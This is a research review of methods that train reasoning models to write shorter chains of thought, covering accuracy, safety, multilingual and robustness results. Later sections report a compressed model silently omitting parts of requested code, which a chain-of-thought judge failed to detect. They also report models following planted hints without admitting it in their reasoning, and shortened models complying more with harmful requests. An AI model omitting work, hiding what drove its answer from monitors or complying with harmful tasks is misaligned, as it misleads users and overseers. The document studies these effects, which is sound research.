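Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that earlier attempts at truncation lost accuracy because of faults in the training procedure, not because of the length limit, and they made three changes to that procedure.

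1. When the limit cuts off many responses, rewards within a group become noisy, and dividing by the group's standard deviation distorts the advantages. They divided by the standard deviation over the whole batch of problems instead. Under ordinary GRPO, accuracy on AIME kept falling, whereas with this change it began to recover after about 100 steps.
2. GRPO caps how far one update can change a token's probability, and tokens beyond the cap drop out of the update. These made up only about 1% of the total, but many were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", with which a model starts a check or a new approach. Raising the upper cap kept more of them in.
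3. Early in training, nearly half the problems had zero reward for all 16 responses, mostly because every response was too long. Later, the model got all 16 right on about 40% of problems. The researchers discarded both groups and drew new problems until the batch was full.

With all three changes, responses shortened quickly and then grew back towards the limit. Without the third change, they stayed at around 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Liu, Dong and colleagues also tried several other length penalties in the same procedure. Each gave a different trade-off between length and accuracy, and none beat the others on both. They conclude that the training procedure matters more than the penalty.

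That conclusion is sound for the penalties they tried, which aimed at responses of about 4,000 tokens, but it doesn't extend to the per-token penalty on the Llama model. Truncation doesn't reward the model for dropping useful reasoning that fits within the limit, whereas a penalty of 0.005 per token rewards cutting tokens from a response of any length.

Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, provide a helpful third case. Their reward is

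*reward = α × correct − 0.001 × |length − target|*

where *correct* is 1 or 0 and the target is the length of the shortest right response to that problem in the group, or the average length if none is right. With α = 1, a right answer 1,500 tokens longer than the target earns −0.5, while a wrong answer of exactly the target length earns 0. The penalty thus applies to wrong answers and can outweigh correctness, and Yi and colleagues used ordinary GRPO. Even so, R1-Distill-1.5B's responses to mathematics problems became 78% shorter and its accuracy rose by 2.5%.

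Part of that gain may come from the limit of 16,000 tokens per response that Yi and colleagues set during testing, because a tight limit favours whichever model writes less. The original 7B model averaged over 11,000 tokens on their AIME problems, so many of its attempts probably hit the limit, and it scored only 36.7%. Liu, Dong and colleagues measured 55.4% for the same model on the 2024 exam with a limit of 32,000 tokens, though the problems may not have been the same.

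Still, accuracy didn't collapse, so an ungated penalty and ordinary GRPO aren't enough to explain what happened to the Llama model. A more likely explanation is that its responses contained few unnecessary tokens to begin with. Seventy-eight tokens is a few lines of arithmetic, and cutting them to 29 must remove some of the steps. R1-Distill started with thousands of tokens, many of them repetition, and still used more than 2,000 after Liu, Dong and colleagues trained it. The target length also matters, since the reward in *ShorterBetter* pulls responses towards a length at which the model has just been right, while the penalty on the Llama model pulls them towards zero. These experiments can't separate the effect of the target from that of the starting length.

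### What equal accuracy can hide

Liu, Dong and colleagues compare their model with the original R1-Distill, which was not trained with reinforcement learning, so gains from the training itself may hide a loss from the token limit. Their results on a stronger model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-8B, give some reason to think so. Training with a 6,000-token limit cut its average response on the 2024 AIME from about 9,900 tokens to 3,900, and its accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Accuracy fell slightly on MATH and rose slightly on three other tests. The researchers attribute the loss to the public training problems, which they consider too easy for this model. They recovered the loss by adding only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaled down, to the original model. This raised AIME accuracy to 66.7% at about 5,000 tokens per response.

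On the 2024 AIME, the original R1-Distill-7B and the version trained to reason in fewer tokens were equally accurate with one attempt per problem. When each model had several attempts, the original solved more problems at least once.

| Attempts per problem | Original | Shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.4% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 83.3% | 75.2% |
| 256 | not reported | 83.3% |

For the single-attempt scores to match, the shortened model must be more consistent, solving some problems nearly every time and others almost never. Dispersed answers make a single response less reliable but give the model more chances to find a solution over several attempts.

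Liu, Dong and colleagues emphasise speed instead, with some justification. On one processor, 256 short attempts took an average of 85 seconds per problem, against 221 seconds for 16 long ones. That helps when a program can pick out the right answer from 256 candidates, which isn't possible for most questions people ask.

Training a model to reason in fewer tokens doesn't always reduce variety. In *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a method called LC-R1 to shorten R1-Distill's reasoning. They tested the original and the trained model on the 2025 AIME with up to 128 attempts per problem, and the two scored almost the same at every number of attempts.

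### Outside the training problems

Cheng and colleagues also ran one of the broader tests of whether shortening carries over to other subjects. They used LC-R1 to train R1-Distill on 2,500 mathematics problems and compared LC-R1 with five other ways of shortening responses. Two of the benchmarks were outside mathematics: GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench, which has programming problems. The model had ten attempts at each programming problem.

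One group of alternatives starts with fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own responses with everything after the first right answer removed. Preference training then teaches it to favour the shortest right response over the longest. O1-Pruner and ThinkPrune instead use reinforcement learning, or something close to it, with rewards that favour short correct answers.

| Method | GPQA, 7B | GPQA, 1.5B | LiveCodeBench, 7B | LiveCodeBench, 1.5B |
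|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.6% | 34.5% | 68.8% | 43.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 39.8% | 22.4% | 67.3% | 39.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 37.2% | 19.8% | 66.9% | 39.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then O1-Pruner | 43.9% | 25.0% | 66.8% | 39.4% |
| O1-Pruner | 45.5% | 32.1% | 66.7% | 42.5% |
| ThinkPrune | 50.3% | 33.6% | 67.8% | 42.7% |
| LC-R1 | 47.2% | 33.6% | 69.0% | 42.4% |

Fine-tuning on short examples reduced accuracy much more on GPQA than on mathematics. The fine-tuned 7B model lost 2.4 points on MATH and 6.8 on GPQA. Its responses to MATH problems shrank by about a third, but in the new subject, science, they grew from about 6,500 tokens to 8,200. The 1.5B model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options, probably because many responses reached the limit of 16,384 tokens without an answer. Arora and Zanette had already found that similar fine-tuning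 and preference training performed worse than cutting off the original model's responses.

Accuracy fell much less with reinforcement learning. LC-R1's largest losses were in mathematics, the subject it trained on, where it also shortened responses the most. On GSM8K, the 7B model's responses shrank by 76% and its accuracy fell by 3.5 points. On GPQA and LiveCodeBench, responses shrank by about 30% and accuracy rose very slightly. So a length penalty applied in mathematics training can be fairly harmless in other subjects, partly because it shortens responses less there.

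In *ShorterBetter*, Yi and colleagues similarly report that responses were 50–80% shorter and just as accurate on tests that included general knowledge and programming as well as mathematics.

More extreme compression can make a model lose knowledge unrelated to its training problems. Xie and colleagues tested CoLaR, which replaces all written working with internal vectors, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It scored 25.4%, close to chance, compared with 46.1% for the Llama model before this training. Their own method, which leaves part of the working in words, scored 42.3%. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same grade-school problems with all its working written out, so some of the loss may come from the narrow training data.

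### Are the checks redundant?

Cheng and colleagues found that 41% of R1-Distill-7B's reasoning came after it had first reached the right answer, and they call this part "invalid thinking". Their method, LC-R1, cuts each training response where the right answer first appears. It rewards the model for ending its reasoning there and for keeping correct responses short overall.

The paper's results suggest that some of this "invalid" thinking is useful. With only the general length reward, the 7B model used 27% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose by 0.3% on average. With only the bonus for stopping at the first right answer, it used 25% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 1.8%. So for a similar reduction in tokens, removing the later checks was worse for accuracy. The 1.5B model also lost more accuracy with the stopping bonus, but its token use fell further too, so that comparison is less clear.

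The likely reason is that Cheng and colleagues defined waste with hindsight. During training, a separate program has the right answer and can use it to identify everything after that answer as unnecessary. The model doesn't have the right answer when it responds to a new question. It can instead learn to stop at the first plausible answer, which is sometimes an error that a check would have caught.

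### Why wrong answers are longer

Researchers often support length penalties by noting that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, which Yi and colleagues cite as evidence of overthinking. Liu, Dong and colleagues divided R1-Distill-7B's responses to the 2024 AIME into steps and counted an average of 245 in right responses and 736 in wrong ones. At about 34 tokens per step, the difference is well over 10,000 tokens.

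However, this doesn't show that length causes errors. Suppose a model uses 4,000 tokens on each of 100 easy problems and gets 90% of them right, and uses 12,000 tokens on each of 100 hard problems and gets 30% right. Its right answers then average 6,000 tokens and its wrong ones 11,000 because of difficulty alone, even though length has no effect on accuracy for either kind of problem. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that the 2025 AIME problems that took the original model more tokens were generally the ones it got wrong more often.

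Comparing responses to the same problem controls for difficulty, but a mistake can still make a response longer. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found a best length for each combination of model and task, beyond which responses were less likely to be correct. It suggests that long responses may reflect backtracking and mistaken steps. In that case the error causes the extra length, and cutting the response short would only stop the model from correcting it. A model that can't find an answer may also continue until it reaches the token limit, producing a long response that is marked wrong.

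The shortened model of Liu, Dong and colleagues provides a more direct test of whether additional steps cause errors. Training cut its wrong responses from 736 steps to 131, yet its accuracy on the exam hardly changed. If the additional steps had caused most of the errors, removing them should have corrected many of the wrong answers. On this exam, the steps seem mostly to have been wasted on problems the model would have failed anyway, so removing them is a good way to save tokens but shouldn't be expected to improve answers. Nohara and colleagues provide stronger evidence that too much reasoning can reduce accuracy, because they changed the length through training and tested every model on the same problems.

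### Larger models and longer training

All of these experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters, and some evidence suggests that their results won't transfer directly to larger ones. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) found that within the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3 families, larger models settled on shorter reasoning, while harder tasks led to longer reasoning. People also give large models harder tasks, so a penalty per token that suits a small model may be wrong for a large one. Larger models also waste tokens, however. In four of them, including R1 itself, Cheng and colleagues found that 35–43% of the reasoning came after the first right answer, about the same as in R1-Distill.

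Training time may matter as much as size. Xie and colleagues reported results after 50 steps, and Arora and Zanette stopped at 100, about when accuracy began to recover in Liu, Dong and colleagues' truncation experiment. Short runs can therefore exaggerate the damage from a limit that leaves enough tokens to reason. They can also understate the damage from a penalty on every token, because the Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K was still falling, from 41.6% to 35.6%, between steps 30 and 50.

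Almost all the training problems were mathematics problems with exact answers that a program could check. Scores are less reliable for reports and answers to ambiguous questions, so a length penalty may train the model to leave out useful parts that the score doesn't reflect.

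## Safety, hallucination and language tests of shortened models

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested whether shortened models still refuse harmful requests and admit that a question has no answer, and how accurate they are in 29 languages. They took shortened versions of six open models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and compared each with its unshortened original under the same prompts, settings and scoring rules. They used four tests:

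- HarmBench contains 400 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. The score is the share that a model handles correctly, by refusing the harmful ones and answering the rest.
- AgentHarm contains 176 harmful tasks that take several steps and tools. The score is the completion rate, so lower is safer.
- FaithEval contains questions that the accompanying text can't answer. The score is how often the model acknowledges this.
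- MMLU-ProX contains exam questions in 29 languages, and the score is overall accuracy.

Qwen3-8B had the widest range of shortened versions. Two came from L1, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a model to match a reasoning length stated in the prompt (L1-Exact) or stay within it (L1-Max). Another used TokenSkip, which drops tokens that add little meaning to the chain of thought. The simplest version added "Be concise" to the model's instructions.

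| Qwen3-8B version | HarmBench | Tokens on HarmBench | AgentHarm (lower is safer) | FaithEval | MMLU-ProX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 682 | 55.5% | 75.8% | 65.9% |
| L1-Exact | 58.8% | 553 | 61.7% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
| L1-Max | 58.0% | 505 | 61.3% | 76.2% | 67.2% |
| "Be concise" | 63.0% | 880 | 52.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 500 | 54.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% |

L1-Exact lost 10 points on HarmBench, or about 40 prompts, which is too many to attribute to chance. It also completed about 11 more of the harmful agent tasks. That rise could be chance, although L1-Max changed by nearly as much. L1-Exact got better at recognising unanswerable questions and at exam questions across languages. A developer who tested only those two abilities would have concluded that L1 had improved the model.

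The HarmBench score combines two kinds of mistake, so a lower score could also mean that the model refused more harmless requests. The AgentHarm result suggests that greater compliance with harmful requests is the more likely explanation, but completing a harmful task also requires capability, which is why Zeng and colleagues excluded small models from AgentHarm.

Across all six models, HarmBench scores fell in 15 of 21 comparisons, rose in five and stayed the same in one. Two of the rises were in models that Zeng and colleagues trained to prefer short, high-quality answers. The L1 versions of R1-Distill-7B scored less than two points below the original, but the original handled only 30.5% of the prompts correctly, so its score had much less room to fall than Qwen3-8B's.

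A separate model, Llama Guard 3, classified the responses to harmful prompts as safe or unsafe. A later version of the paper includes an audit of 513 of these classifications, and people agreed with 90% of them. Llama Guard missed 20 of the 195 responses that people considered unsafe and flagged 30 of the 318 that they considered safe. If its error rates were the same for every model, they would shrink the measured differences, so a true gap of 12 percentage points in unsafe responses would be measured as about 10. Errors could create a false gap only if their rates differed between models. The published totals combine all the models, so they don't show whether the rates differed.

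### An efficiency score that can hide harm

To compare methods across different models, Zeng and colleagues combine each test score with the number of tokens saved:

*E = (new score ÷ original score)² × √(original length ÷ new length)*

A result above 1 counts as a net gain and one below 1 as a net loss. Squaring the first ratio gives changes in the test score more weight than changes in length. Even so, a model can lose 16% of its original score and still break even if it halves its output, or 29% if it cuts its output to a quarter of the original length.

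This happened with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba that other researchers had shortened with O1-Pruner. Its HarmBench score fell from 64.2% to 54.2%, while its average output fell from 1,718 tokens to 847:

*E = (54.2 ÷ 64.2)² × √(1,718 ÷ 847) = 0.713 × 1.424 = 1.02*

The formula thus counts a 10-point loss in safety as a small gain. Zeng and colleagues suggest that pruning may offer a favourable balance at this size, but note that they have only one example. The pruned model is worse for anyone who needs it to refuse harmful requests. One of the shortened 8-billion-parameter models in the study lost 9.5 points on HarmBench, yet the formula gave it 1.33 because its output was less than a third as long.

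Zeng and colleagues calculate the score separately for each test because an average could hide a loss. L1-Exact on Qwen3-8B scores 0.81 on HarmBench, 1.39 on MMLU-ProX and 1.29 on FaithEval, which average 1.16. Separate scores still don't show the harm to QwQ-32B, because the saving in tokens hides it within a single test.

They also recalculated the Qwen3-8B scores with nine combinations of exponents. The L1 versions showed the same pattern, a loss on HarmBench and gains on the other two tests, in 53 of 54 cases. The QwQ-32B result depends much more on the exponents. Raising the first one from 2 to 3 lowers the result from 1.02 to 0.86.

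Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *EffiReason-Bench*, propose a stricter formula for comparing accuracy with token use. It compares the odds of a right answer before and after shortening, then combines the result with the token saving through a weighted harmonic mean, so that a large saving can't easily make up for a loss of accuracy. The pruned QwQ-32B scores 0.87 by this formula. Whether the trade is acceptable still depends on how many saved tokens would justify a lost refusal, and a formula can't settle that, so developers should publish the HarmBench scores themselves.

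### Shorter reasoning or further training

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the harm may occur because further training overwrites parameters that earlier safety training had set, or because a shorter chain of thought leaves the model fewer tokens for checking whether a request is harmful.

Their length measurements suggest that the second explanation is incomplete. On HarmBench, TokenSkip and L1-Max shortened Qwen3-8B's output to almost the same length, 500 and 505 tokens, but its score fell by 3.5 points with TokenSkip and 10.8 with L1-Max. Results were similarly mixed for merging, which combines the parameters of a reasoning model with those of a model that answers more briefly. Two ways of merging an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model cut its output from 1,378 tokens to 438 and 439, but one raised its HarmBench score from 71.5% to 75.2% and the other lowered it to 64.0%.

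Response length on a safety test also depends partly on whether the model refuses, because a refusal is usually shorter than a full answer. This may be why Qwen3-8B wrote more on HarmBench when told to be concise, since it also handled fewer prompts correctly. In five of the 21 comparisons, the supposedly shortened model wrote more on HarmBench than the original.

These results don't prove that further training caused the damage. The L1 comparisons lack a control in which the same model is trained on the same problems without a length target. If that control also lost 10 points, the length target would not be the cause, whereas no loss would make the target the likely cause.

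That control is useful because models can become more willing to comply with harmful requests after training on harmless reasoning problems, as *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes. Adding a little safety reasoning to the training of a Llama model restored much of its tendency to refuse such requests, though it gave less protection against WildJailbreak, a large and varied collection of hostile prompts. The reverse confusion is also possible, because safety training sometimes shortens reasoning. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), a safety-training method called STAR-1 cut Qwen3-8B's average response to science questions from about 7,550 tokens to 3,450, while another method cut it only to 6,540.

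Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter L1 model on StrongReject, a set of 60 hostile prompts. It was less safe than similar models, and they attribute this to its training on science and mathematics alone. They then trained it for 300 more steps on safety examples, still with a target length for each response, and its safety improved, so training can control length and improve refusal at the same time.

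In the models trained for safety, longer reasoning produced more safe responses. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports the opposite for three DeepSeek-R1 models whose reasoning was limited at run time. As the limit fell from 1,024 tokens to single digits, harmful responses on StrongReject became less common, and they were rarest with no reasoning. On WildJailbreak, changing the limit between 1,024 and 32 tokens made little difference.

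A plausible explanation for the conflict is that safety training taught the L1 models to use their reasoning to consider harm, whereas the R1 models used theirs to work out how to comply. Neither experiment tests this directly, but together the results make it hard to argue that shorter reasoning is inherently less safe.

### Questions with no answer

The largest losses on FaithEval were in small models. L1-Exact lowered the score of DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 51.0% to 34.6% and cut its average output on the test from 1,125 tokens to 395. This looks like under-thinking, in which the model answers before detecting that the information it needs is missing.

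However, another small model, R1-Distill-1.5B, lost just as much even though its output grew from 487 tokens to 691. Its score fell from 53.2% to 36.4% after training with Thinkless, which teaches a model to choose between a quick answer and full reasoning. L1-Exact, by contrast, improved Qwen3-8B's score on the test with 29% fewer tokens. Model size and training method seem to matter at least as much as the number of tokens saved.

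Zeng and colleagues used only the unanswerable questions from FaithEval, so a model that always declined to answer would score 100%. A higher score may therefore reflect greater reluctance to answer rather than better judgment about when to answer.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer reasoning can make a model more or less reluctant to answer. When Grok-3 mini reasoned for longer about factual questions, it stopped giving some false answers, but in 93% of those cases it declined to answer rather than answering correctly. With gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new false answers at higher effort were to questions it had previously declined.

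In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) trained four models with four to eight billion parameters on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, and tested them on both kinds. They rewarded the models for answering correctly when possible and declining otherwise. In one version of the training, they also subtracted 0.0001 from the reward for each token beyond a minimum length, while a control version had no length penalty.

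| Training | Reasoning on unanswerable questions | Reasoning on answerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,261 tokens | 1,055 tokens | – |
| No length penalty | 1,170 tokens | 1,068 tokens | −2 points |
| Length penalty | 243 tokens | 275 tokens | −9 points |

Both kinds of training made the models decline unanswerable questions more often. A model can therefore reason for a fifth as long and still get better at noticing missing information, provided training rewards this. The penalty lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about seven more points, a loss that a test with only unanswerable questions would not have shown.

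The penalty also made the models less responsive to a request for care. When Tsvilodub and colleagues told the smaller models that a task was very important and needed detailed reasoning, those trained without a penalty added 341 tokens on unanswerable questions, while those trained with one added 103. A limitation is that the usual prompt included a warning that information might be missing, and the models may decline less often without it.

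Larger commercial models may be less sensitive to reasoning length. In *HalluWorld* (2026), which measures false statements about simulated worlds, GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 4.8–5.0% at every run-time reasoning setting, including none. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate was 7.2% without reasoning and about 8% with it. On questions of cause and effect, its error rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1% at the highest setting.

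### The same limit in different languages

Shortening has no consistent effect on multilingual accuracy either. L1-Exact raised R1-Distill-7B's MMLU-ProX score from 35.5% to 39.7%, but VeriThinker, which trains a model to check solutions, lowered it to 25.3%. Zeng and colleagues report an overall score for the 29 languages, so a gain in some could hide a loss in others.

One reason to expect uneven effects across languages is that the same content takes more tokens in some than in others. Goyal and Ray (2026) measured this for Qwen3-8B in *Mind the Cap*, using parallel translations. German took 1.56 times as many tokens as English, Swahili 1.94 times and Thai 2.55 times.

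They then gave the model grade-school mathematics problems under different output limits. With a limit of 256 tokens, it got only 6.2% of the Thai problems right when it reasoned in Thai. Raising the limit to 652 tokens, to allow for the extra length of Thai text, increased accuracy to 45.1%. At a limit of 1,024 tokens, a similar allowance made almost no difference. But even with a generous limit, the model got 79% of the German problems right and only 47% of the Thai ones and 34% of the Swahili ones, so token counts explain the gap only under tight limits.

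A penalty per token would create a similar inequality during training. At 0.0001 per token, the penalty would be 0.10 for reasoning that takes 1,000 tokens in English and about 0.26 for the same content in Thai. By the stopping condition, the model should stop reasoning sooner in Thai even when continuing would be just as useful. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, recommends setting budgets in words for this reason.

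Measuring length in words instead of tokens wouldn't remove every difference between languages, because models may also reason at greater length in some. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which covers 43 languages, Claude cost 2.22 times as much in Thai as in English at a fixed effort setting, and was 5.1 points less accurate. For GPT, question length predicted output length less well, so the way a language divides into tokens doesn't fully explain how much the model writes.

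Asking for brevity doesn't always hurt, however. Goyal and Ray told Qwen3-8B that it had either 128 or 2,048 tokens but kept the real limit at 2,048, which separates the effect of asking for brevity from that of a hard limit. The model got 63.2% of Thai problems right when told it had 128 tokens and 58.1% when told it had 2,048. This was the only one of four main comparisons with a statistically clear difference.

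### Misleading inputs and unfamiliar subjects

In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied shorter reasoning without further training by prompting Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B either to skip their reasoning or to stay within a token budget. The models answered multiple-choice competition mathematics questions with and without misleading cues, such as a user's suggestion of a particular answer or a claim that most people had chosen it.

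Both kinds of prompt made the models change their answers more often in response to the cues, even after the researchers allowed for ordinary variation between attempts. When the models skipped their reasoning, this inconsistency nearly doubled. Further training can't explain the result, but a model that hasn't worked through a hard problem is less likely to find the answer, which makes following a hint more reasonable. A test using questions the models could answer reliably in either condition would show whether they were more easily swayed or just less able to find the answer.

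The token budget also made the influence of the cues harder to detect. It cut reasoning from 78% to 33% of Qwen3-8B's response, and the models became less likely to mention the cue that had changed their answer.

Irrelevant text in a prompt can by itself shorten a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models given such text reasoned for less time and checked their work less. If a length penalty has already made a model check its work less, irrelevant text might reduce its checking further.

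The largest losses of robustness occur in models that replace written reasoning with internal vectors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, altered mathematics questions to mislead each model while leaving the right answers unchanged. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a small Llama model with written reasoning fell from 40.7% to 25.3%. The accuracy of CODI, which builds on the same Llama model but reasons in vectors, fell from 56.0% to 3.9%. Four other vector-based models scored between 0.2% and 4.2% on the altered questions.

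These were worst-case tests that used full access to the models' parameters, and such tests may expose weaknesses more easily when there is no written text between the question and the answer. The vector-based models were also generally less robust when Chen and colleagues added irrelevant information containing numbers, which required no access to the parameters. Replacing written reasoning with vectors is a much bigger change than shortening it, so these results are a poor guide to the damage from an ordinary length penalty. They show, however, that a model can be more accurate than its written-reasoning counterpart on unaltered questions but far less accurate on altered ones.

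Shortened models have far less trouble with ordinary questions in new subjects. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trains a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to write less on mathematics and tests it on general knowledge, law and science. One version cut the average response from 4,401 tokens to 1,179, and its accuracy fell from 59.6% to 57.7%. Another averaged 935 tokens and got 60.6% right.

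*ExpThink* (2026) reports larger gains after similar training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 16.0% to 25.4% on GPQA-Diamond, but the first score is well below chance, so the shortened model may simply have finished more of its responses. Its improvement from 38.8% to 44.2% on MMLU is better evidence, since both scores are well above chance.

LC-R1 shortened responses less outside mathematics. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports a more extreme case in science and programming, where accuracy held up or improved but token use didn't fall and sometimes rose considerably. A prompt that forced short reasoning in every subject did reduce accuracy on science questions. *PACE* (2026), which presents another shortening method with good results outside its training subject, still calls for tests on a wider range of subjects, prompts and answer formats.

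## Behaviour of the same model trained with and without a length penalty

A model trained with a length penalty practises thousands of mathematics problems and also learns to write less. Separating these two effects requires comparing it with a model trained by the same reinforcement learning on the same problems, but with the penalty set to zero. The L1 comparisons lacked this control.

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour a good deal without a length penalty. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying the hint. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong hints and seldom mentioned them. If the researchers had added a length penalty and compared the result only with the original model, they might have blamed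 the penalty for both habits.

Even Arora and Zanette's control, trained with no length penalty (α = 0), wrote shorter responses than the original model. In a later version of their paper, they traced this to the training software, which divided each response's contribution to the update by the response's length and so gave extra weight to the tokens in short correct responses. Without that division, training with no penalty left response length unchanged.

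Luc Feron and a co-author (2026) used controls of this kind in *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, which came from a two-week project in the MATS research training programme. They trained Qwen3-4B and an eight-billion-parameter Nemotron model on about 2,400 of Arora and Zanette's mathematics problems, with the same length penalty, applied only to correct answers. They also tested Arora and Zanette's published R1-Distill models. Their most heavily penalised version of Qwen3-4B wrote about 15% as much as the original.

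Accuracy on the 2025 AIME stayed about the same during training. But the model attempted each of the 30 problems only once, and chance alone can easily move such a score by nine percentage points, so this check rules out only a large loss. The more interesting tests did not involve mathematics.

### Shortcuts

Feron and a co-author gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. The original model recited the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with a length penalty (α = 0.4), it was right 84% of the time. In half of the wrong attempts, it checked a paragraph at a time and reported no errors. If those attempts had succeeded, its accuracy would have been about 92%.

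The model chose its method at the start of its chain of thought, so the length penalty affected its choice of method as well as its wording. Reciting the text takes at least 2,500 tokens, and the model had apparently learned to avoid methods that would require long outputs, even on a kind of task that never appeared in training.

When the researchers asked for step-by-step work, the model went back to checking words, so training had changed its default method without removing its ability to use the old one. This is more encouraging than Tsvilodub and colleagues' finding that penalised models added much less reasoning when told that a task was important. Asking for a specific method may work where a general request for care doesn't, but users would have to know to ask.

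This result comes from one text with one error, and each percentage is based on 100 attempts. A ten-point difference would arise by chance roughly one time in fifty. A bigger weakness is that the comparison is with the original model rather than the control, so the mathematics training may have caused some of the loss.

The code test did include a control. It used tasks from a refactoring benchmark, in which a model receives a class (a bundle of related functions, called methods) and must turn one method into a standalone function, redirect any code that used the old method, and return the complete working code. Feron and the co-author ran each task 50 times on the original Qwen3-4B, the control and their most compressed model.

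On two tasks, the compressed model's success rate dropped sharply. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class, but it often stopped just before the place where the old method had been, omitting everything after that point. None of the omitted methods needed changing. When the researchers reordered the methods so that a later one did need editing, performance recovered completely.

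The model kept writing when there was still an edit to make, which rules out the simplest explanation, that it had learned to stop at a certain length. Feron and the co-author call this behaviour a nuanced form of laziness and argue that the model completes the task in essence. That seems too generous, because the request was for the full code, and a user who replaced the old file with the model's output would lose working methods. Leaving out unchanged code would be correct, however, in a tool that accepts only the changed lines.

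An AI judge that read the chain of thought also couldn't tell when the model was going to leave methods out, so a developer would have to run the code to find the fault.

The control trained for 100 steps, while the compressed model trained for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and another 60 at α = 0.6, so some of the difference could come from the longer training. Two tasks are also too few to show how common the habit is.

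Arora and Zanette searched their models' chains of thought on MATH problems for words such as "verify", "wait" and "alternatively". By this count, the original 7B model checked its work 4.6 times per problem and tried a different approach 6.3 times. After training with a length penalty of α = 0.4, the figures fell to 1.2 and 2.1. The counts have no control, and a shorter response is likely to contain fewer words of any kind. Still, they suggest that a length penalty removes more than repetition.

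### Refusals and ordinary chat

Feron and a co-author expected a length penalty to increase both terse refusals and full compliance without caveats, because both are short. They gave three models 2,500 prompts about fraud and deception from the safety test SaladBench, and an AI judge sorted the responses into four groups: full compliance, compliance with caveats, refusal with an explanation, and terse refusal.

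Only half of the prediction came true. Compared with the controls, terse refusals rose by roughly 5 percentage points in Qwen3-4B, 8 in R1-Distill-7B and 3 in the Nemotron model. Explained refusals fell, and compliance changed only slightly, rising in some models and falling in others. With 2,500 prompts, the first two increases are much too large to be due to chance, while the third is less certain.

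The length penalty had little effect on whether the models refused a request, but it tended to make them refuse without an explanation. This disadvantages people with a legitimate reason to ask, such as someone preparing fraud training for bank staff, because an explanation might help them rephrase the request. The likely cause is that the penalty counted tokens in the final answer as well as in the chain of thought. Penalising only the chain of thought might preserve the explanations, but the experiment didn't test this.

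This result is milder than the ten-point loss on HarmBench in the L1 versions of Qwen3-8B. The difference may be due to the lack of a control in the L1 comparison, but the training method and prompts also differed. This result also covers only fraud, and a model might behave differently when asked about weapons or malware.

To test ordinary use, Feron and the co-author took 100 single-question conversations from WildBench, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. They compared Qwen3-4B trained for 100 steps at α = 0.4 with the control trained for the same number of steps. An AI judge read only the final answers and checked them for confident falsehoods, confusion or wavering, a hostile tone, and too much or too little information. The two models' results were very similar.

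This is the cleanest comparison in the work, but it is too small to detect subtle differences. If 10% of the control's answers contained a confident falsehood and 15% of the penalised model's did, a sample of 100 would often fail to show the difference. The question about information also combined giving too much with giving too little. A penalty could plausibly turn rambling answers into incomplete ones, and the score might not change.

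### Does the reasoning admit to a hint?

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that models that reason for longer are generally easier to monitor. In the underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues list length penalties among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline. But they measured the effect of length by changing the reasoning effort of already trained models, not by training them with a length penalty.

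A more direct test is to plant a hint in a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions that it used the hint. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) put a sentence before a multiple-choice question saying that a Stanford professor favours a particular option.

1. The model answers the question without the hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a different option.
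3. The researchers keep only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. A second model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges that the hint caused the switch.

In one example, the model is asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. Without a hint, it correctly answers Mississippian. With a professor's hint in favour of Hohokam, the model notes in one chain of thought that Mississippian fits best but defers to the professor, which counts as an admission. In another, it gives the same answer but simply asserts that the Hohokam built the mounds, so a reader could not tell where the answer came from.

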